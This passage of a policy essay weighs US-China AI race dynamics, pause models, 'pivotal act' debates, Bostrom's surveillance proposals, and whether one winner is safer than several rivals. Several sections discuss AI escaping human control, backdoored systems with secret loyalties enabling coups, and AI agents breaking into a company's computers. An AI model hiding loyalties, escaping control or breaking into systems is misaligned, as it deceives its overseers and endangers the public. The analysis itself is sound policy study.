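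A country that races is more likely to finish first, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both countries. A country that pauses to work on safety can still win, and if it does, its AI is certain to be safe. Winning safely has a payoff of 1, and losing to a safe rival has a payoff of 0 if the winner takes everything. The disaster has a payoff of −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1.

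The game has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- **Safe Harmony:** Both countries pause, because the disaster would be too terrible to risk.
- **Trust:** Each country pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Preemption:** Both race, because each fears losing more than it fears the disaster. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
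- **Subversion:** The leader pauses, but the follower races in the hope of overtaking it.

Their formulas make it possible to test how much the result depends on the 15 percent figure. This table assumes that the two countries are level, that the winner takes everything, and that there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence:

| Chance that a racing winner loses control | Both pausing is stable if *C* is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is above |
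|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

At a 15 percent risk, the countries are in Preemption if *C* is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. The 15 percent figure matters a great deal when *C* is fairly low. For example, if the disaster is twice as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is possible at a 15 percent risk but not at 5 percent.

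A higher risk also makes a country less willing to pause alone. The model assumes that taking more risk makes a racer faster, so a country that pauses while its rival races is more likely to lose. If racing at 30 percent risk were no faster than at 15 percent, the thresholds in the last row would be about 0.3 and 3.1, and greater danger would favor pausing in both cases. Whether fear of losing control would lead to a moratorium therefore depends partly on whether the most dangerous methods are also the fastest.

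The thresholds also depend on the other assumptions. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the thresholds at 15 percent risk fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the model's uncertainty about the technology lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a racer is less sure that going faster will bring victory. A big lead produces Subversion. If the leader would have a 95 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, the leader always does best by pausing, but the follower races unless *C* is above about 3.9.

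The evidence for the 15 percent figure is thin. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about how much of the danger comes from racing or whether a pause would remove it.

The model is more hopeful than Tan's because pausing reduces the risk of disaster even if the rival races, since the country that pauses might still finish first. In Tan's race, a rival that is sure to go ahead creates the same risk whether or not you wait. The model leaves out the possibility that the loser of a safe race would attack before the winner could use its superintelligence. It also leaves out cheating, though in the Trust world even one suspected secret project could restart the race.

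Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Polls support part of this. In one survey, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The evidence about governments is weaker. President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

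### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China began a much more modest kind of cooperation when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call them the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are only about systems far more capable than people.

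Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the United States and China would share good practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

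That understanding could reduce the risk of a war that no person chose to start. But VOA notes that neither government put it in a written statement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that neither has explained how anyone would check compliance. The understanding also wouldn't prevent a president from ordering an AI system to attack, which is the danger in Herd's scenario.

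The incident channel could be more useful in the near future. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents like these broke into a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing might think the United States was attacking. A prompt explanation through the channel could help if they believed it.

The technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The channel would also work only if both sides answered it. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter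 shot down a Chinese balloon.

None of this amounts to the restraint that Patell and Guest describe, although they think regular talks could prepare the way for stronger commitments. American policy is moving away from one of their main proposals, which is to leave chips in another country as a deposit. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centers abroad, though he hadn't yet discussed it with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Such a ban would make it much harder to deposit American chips abroad.

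A moratorium seems even further away. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead, which he describes as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both countries are most tempted to race under these conditions. McGuire thinks the two countries may not be able to achieve much more than September's limited results for now. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

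## Would one winner be safer than several rivals?

If rivals can't agree on much more than talks and an incident channel, the contest might end only when one of them wins. A single permanent winner would remove the danger of war between owners of superintelligence, which grows with the number of owners. Everyone's safety would then depend on how the winner came to power, who controlled it, and whether it controlled its own AI.

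### Who stops the next project?

The best-known argument that somebody must act first comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, fears AI that escapes human control, not AI that obeys a ruthless owner. His argument has four steps:

1. Holding back only buys time. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky guesses that within two years of the first group being able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. If the big developers all refrained, smaller ones would get there later unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.
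2. Building something harmless doesn't help. A sponge is perfectly safe, he points out, but it won't stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later.
3. So while only one or a few groups have powerful AI, one of them has to use it to stop everyone else. This is the pivotal act.
4. A weak system can't do this. If there were a mild way to stop every other project, people could use it now, without waiting for better AI.

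Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems. He uses it as a slight overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation, because he thinks every realistic option is too politically unacceptable to discuss. He expects the alternative to be so bad that he would settle for a system that could perform such an act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

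The argument is strong if nearly every later project would be fatal. In Herd's scenario, though, later systems obey their owners, and most owners want peace. The first owner might also have milder options than shutting everyone down. One commenter in a 2022 online discussion of pivotal acts suggested that a safe leading system could supply vaccines, shut down only systems that attacked someone, and help rivals reach agreements while its lead grew. But the commenter noted that a careless project might overtake a careful one that spends time on safety.

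A single pivotal act would also not be enough. Burning every GPU would leave the designs, the engineers and probably the factories, so somebody could start making chips again within a few years. The winner would have to keep watching for new projects, potentially forever.

### Policing a vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what such permanent watching would involve. He supposes that some future technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless people change how the world is governed. He calls this an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that no such technology exists. He argues that a general solution would need both extremely effective policing within countries and a world authority that could settle the most dangerous disputes between them.

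Policing is meant for technologies that let a few people cause mass destruction. Reducing the number of people who want to do so wouldn't help much. Bostrom estimates that halving that number might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because the number of attackers needed could be anywhere from one to very many. The police would have to intercept practically all of them. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

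Watching citizens does little to stop governments from attacking each other, and might make wars worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. If a technology rewards whoever strikes first, states need an authority that can forbid all of them to use it. That authority might order states to dismantle every nuclear weapon and send inspectors to check, or keep some weapons itself in case anyone broke the ban. For some technologies, the world would need both surveillance of citizens and an authority over states. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

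Bostrom accepts that one superpower could in theory do the authority's job, if it were dominant enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency. But he warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured the government, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

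Bostrom's argument justifies a much narrower power than a winner would have. It calls for an authority that can stop a few catastrophic acts that almost everyone opposes, and such an authority doesn't need to decide what people may read or whom they elect. But it could also use collars that recognize bomb makers to find dissidents. Bostrom suggests that governments might build the monitoring system in advance and wait to use it fully until they need it, since building it could take years and a new danger might give only days of warning. That makes sense for a sudden pandemic weapon, but a finished, idle surveillance system would be very useful to anyone planning to seize power.

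### Critch's objections

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could kill everyone and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will eventually. But he rejects the conclusion that the first group with safe AGI should force the others to stop, whether by hacking, destroying hardware, spreading propaganda or making threats.

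He thinks merely planning such an act would do harm. Other companies would hear about the plan, partly from former employees, and fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would then take more risks to get AGI first. This is the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, and it would begin long before anyone had a weapon.

The plan would also damage the group that made it. According to Critch, the group would have to hire people comfortable treating the rest of the world as an opponent. As the group grew, its members would start to suspect each other of disloyalty. Once they had a powerful system, they would be under pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. In a follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that employees willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day decide to attack their own company for the same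 reason.

Critch's last objection is that the argument assumes one group must do everything. A company will probably develop lesser abilities that surprise people before it has AGI, and it can show these abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch favors developing ways to disable computers in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to use them.

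The best reply in the discussion was that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter agreed with Critch about the dangers of encouraging companies to act alone, but argued that people who favor pivotal acts generally imagine a world in which most institutions don't take the risk seriously. Telling them that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. On this view, they are more pessimistic than Critch about persuasion but haven't made a logical mistake. The evidence since then is mixed. Governments have now seen AI agents break into real companies' computers, which is the kind of demonstration Critch had in mind. But the United States and China haven't agreed to stop anyone, and have so far agreed only to talk and share information.

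In a follow-up essay, Critch proposes replacing the pivotal act with a pivotal process, in which many governments and companies each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet much more secure and uses pulse emitters to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Some countries might design the emitters while others install them. Critch claims that such a process would be safer and more practical than a laboratory trying to change the world alone, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

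Yudkowsky answered that Critch had only made the plan sound milder. In the discussion below the essay, he asked what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the "world global dictatorship" that ran the emitters. Another commenter asked whether the system would fire into China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there. These questions are fair because any arrangement that can stop a determined government must be able to coerce it.

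But it matters how many parties must agree before anyone uses that power. Suppose, as an invented example, that five institutions share control of the emitters and vote independently. Each has a 90 percent chance of voting to fire in a real emergency and a 10 percent chance of going along with an attempt to misuse the system.

| Votes needed to fire | Chance of firing in a real emergency | Chance of firing in an attempted abuse |
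|---|---|---|
| 1, and a single institution has it | 90% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring a majority makes the system more reliable and harder to abuse than giving one institution control of it. That advantage would disappear if one country dominated the other four, so it depends on something like a balance of power. Critch's proposal is therefore better than a pivotal act if several powers can be persuaded to take part, but it doesn't help someone who has tried to persuade them and failed.

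Another comment in the same discussion distinguished an institution that causes no harm itself from one that leaves people safer. In early 2020, American regulators prevented harm from bad Covid-19 tests by blocking tests in general, and the resulting shortage did much more damage. Similarly, a careful laboratory that refused to act might avoid destroying the world itself but leave someone else to destroy it. The commenter thought most of humanity's hope lay in a pivotal act, while a critic put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 percent. Both views were personal judgments, and neither person had data to settle the matter.

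### What would hold the winner to its offer?

Some advocates of winning the race hope that the winner won't need to attack anyone. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort experts' views into three groups. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work without overturning the balance of power. The dominance doctrine, which matters most here, has three parts:

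- Whoever first automates AI research gets a lead that keeps growing.
- The leader turns its AI into weapons and defenses that give it a decisive strategic advantage.
- It uses that advantage, by threats or by force, to shut down every other AI program and make its position permanent.

In a gentler version, a coalition of democracies gets far ahead and then offers its rivals a deal. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to propose one to China once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on superintelligence and rules for its safe use. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. Amodei has hoped for an "eternal 1991," in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Amadori and colleagues note that supporters use these outcomes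 as a reason to try to win, without confidently predicting that the democracies will.

The offer is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem, because a winner able to disarm everyone could break its promise without being punished. The rival also has to decide when it knows it is losing but may still be able to sabotage the leader. Suppose the rival values a kept promise at 60, a broken one at 0, and a last attempt at sabotage at 20 on average. It should accept only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the winner will keep its word, now and under every future government.

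Ukraine's experience will make a winner's promise to treat its rivals well harder to believe. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. The United States did treat West Germany and Japan generously after defeating them in 1945, but it wanted their help against the Soviet Union, and a winner with no rivals left wouldn't need allies.

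The best reason to expect the winner to keep its word is that it would give up very little by sharing its wealth in a highly automated economy. Its promise to share is therefore more believable than its promise not to interfere. The second promise is harder to keep because the winner would have to make sure that nobody was secretly building a rival system. That might require inspectors in every large Chinese building, which China's government would surely consider interference.

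The comparison with 1991 also offers limited reassurance, because the United States had no military equal in the 1990s but still couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. A winner would have to be much more powerful than the United States was then, or much more willing to use force, to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

### Who would the winner be?

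So far "the winner" has meant a country, but control could pass to a few people inside it. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups," in which somebody takes over the government by taking over its AI. An engineer or a hacker could do this with a backdoor that makes the system obey them. Whoever controlled the system could then ignore courts, elections and the army.

They quote a report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who are especially worried about secret loyalties. An AI system might appear to serve the law and the public while secretly advancing one person's interests. Companies can copy AI systems, so a few compromised ones could become an entire workforce with the same loyalty. Davidson and his coauthors think the leaders of AI projects are the greatest danger, particularly if they have replaced their staff with AI.

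Coups have often failed because they needed too many people to cooperate. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, some troops changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient AI soldiers and officials wouldn't refuse unless someone had designed them to. Laws could require such a design, and several independent groups could check for backdoors, but the people running a secret national project in a race to win would probably be reluctant to take the time for either.

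Small yearly risks therefore accumulate for a single winner, as they do for a group of rivals. Even if the winner begins as a well-run democracy, a 0.5 percent chance each year that somebody seizes control of it adds up to about 39 percent over a century. With several powers, any one of them could also suffer a coup, but the others would remain free to resist, shelter refugees and show people that they could live differently.

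### A ten percent chance of alignment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, tentatively holding that several AI systems are safer than one. They suppose for illustration that each new system, which pursues its own goals, has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a safe future, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Even if most aren't, people might gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

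Their conclusion depends on how many friendly systems people need. Here is the chance of getting enough of them, if each system independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned:

| Surviving systems | At least 5% are aligned | At least 20% are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 13% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.2% |

With a large population, the aligned share is almost certain to be close to 10 percent. That is enough if 5 percent of the systems can protect humanity, but not if it takes 20 percent. In the second case, people would do better to gamble on a single system.

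The systems' flaws probably wouldn't be independent, either. AI companies use similar training methods and much of the same data, and some train their models on other companies' outputs. If one shared mistake determines whether all the systems are aligned or none are, a hundred systems are no safer than one. Suppose this kind of all-or-nothing outcome and full independence are equally likely. The chance that at least one of 20 systems is aligned then falls from 88 to 49 percent. That is still much better than the 10 percent chance for a single system, so the argument holds even with a fair amount of correlation, if a few allies are enough.

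Persistent war is a more serious problem. People could become civilian casualties of a long conflict between AI systems, even if some of those systems were on their side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this problem and accept that if such conflict is likely enough, people would be safer gambling once on a single system. Starting from the 88 percent figure, a 1 percent yearly chance of a war that kills everyone would reduce humanity's chance of survival to 10 percent after about 216 years. At 5 percent a year, it would take about 42 years.

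In Herd's scenario the AI systems are obedient, so safety depends on whether their owners are decent. Most people would put that chance well above 10 percent. Suppose it is 90 percent for each of ten owners. If a single bad owner can ruin everything, the chance that ten owners are safe is only 35 percent, and one winner, at 90 percent, would be much safer. If six decent owners can restrain the rest, the chance rises to 99.8 percent, and ten owners are safer than one. The comparison therefore depends mainly on whether decent owners can defend themselves against bad ones.

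That comparison makes a single winner look slightly safer than it would be, because it assumes the winner is an owner picked at random. Owners who are willing to use force are more likely to win by force. Owners who cut corners on safety may also finish sooner, which would make the winning AI less likely to be under control.

### Which catastrophes could people undo?

Both outcomes could end in disaster, but not equally often in the same one.

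| Catastrophe | With one winner | With several rivals | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war that kills everyone | Most likely while the winner is taking power | Possible for as long as the rivals can attack each other | No |
| AI that escapes its owners and takes control | Fewer systems to control, but possibly one built in a hurry | More systems, and continuing pressure to cut corners | Probably not, once it is stronger than everyone else |
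| Permanent dictatorship | Could cover the whole world | Could arise in some countries while others stay free | Possibly, if a later ruler gives up power |
| A long life in hiding | No other power to flee to | Another power might offer protection | Yes, if the hunt ends while the group is still healthy |

Of these outcomes, only extinction is certainly permanent. A war that caused the devastation Bostrom defines could leave 85 percent of people alive, and they might rebuild within a few generations. An AI system's escape could be almost as final as extinction, even if the system let people live, because they would have no way to regain control. But people could recover from an early escape by a weaker system, as companies have recovered from the break-ins of 2026.

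Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the people or the army rebelled, the economy failed, or a foreign enemy won. A worldwide dictator with superintelligence could guard against all of these. Surveillance would expose rebels, machines would do the work, and there would be no foreign countries. Loyal AI systems might carry out the ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. The dictatorship could then end only if somebody at the top chose to change the system, as Spain's King Juan Carlos did after he inherited Francisco Franco's dictatorship in 1975. That possibility makes dictatorship less final than extinction, though someone who expected it to involve endless cruelty might reasonably consider it worse.

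People in hiding have a chance at a better future only while they remain healthy, skilled and numerous enough to use it. Hiding is therefore the easiest of the four to reverse at first, but the chance shrinks with every year underground.

A fair comparison must also include the danger of trying to win. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bid for sole control has a 25 percent chance of causing a devastating war and, if it avoids that, a 25 percent chance of producing an AI that escapes. If it avoids both, the winner has an 80 percent chance of ruling decently. The bid then has only a 45 percent chance of ending well. A balance among several powers with a 60 percent chance of lasting would be a better choice, even though it would be less safe than a winner already in place. Any real estimates would be personal judgments, since nobody has seen either outcome.

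A balance also leaves more options open. Several rivals could later create a common authority with limited powers, whereas a winner with permanent control might never share it. Yudkowsky's warning still applies, because waiting is dangerous too. If a balance carries a 1 percent risk of ruin each year, the risk over ten years is nearly 10 percent. The delay would be worthwhile only if people used it to improve the odds of a good settlement enough to offset that risk, for instance from 50 percent to at least 56 percent.
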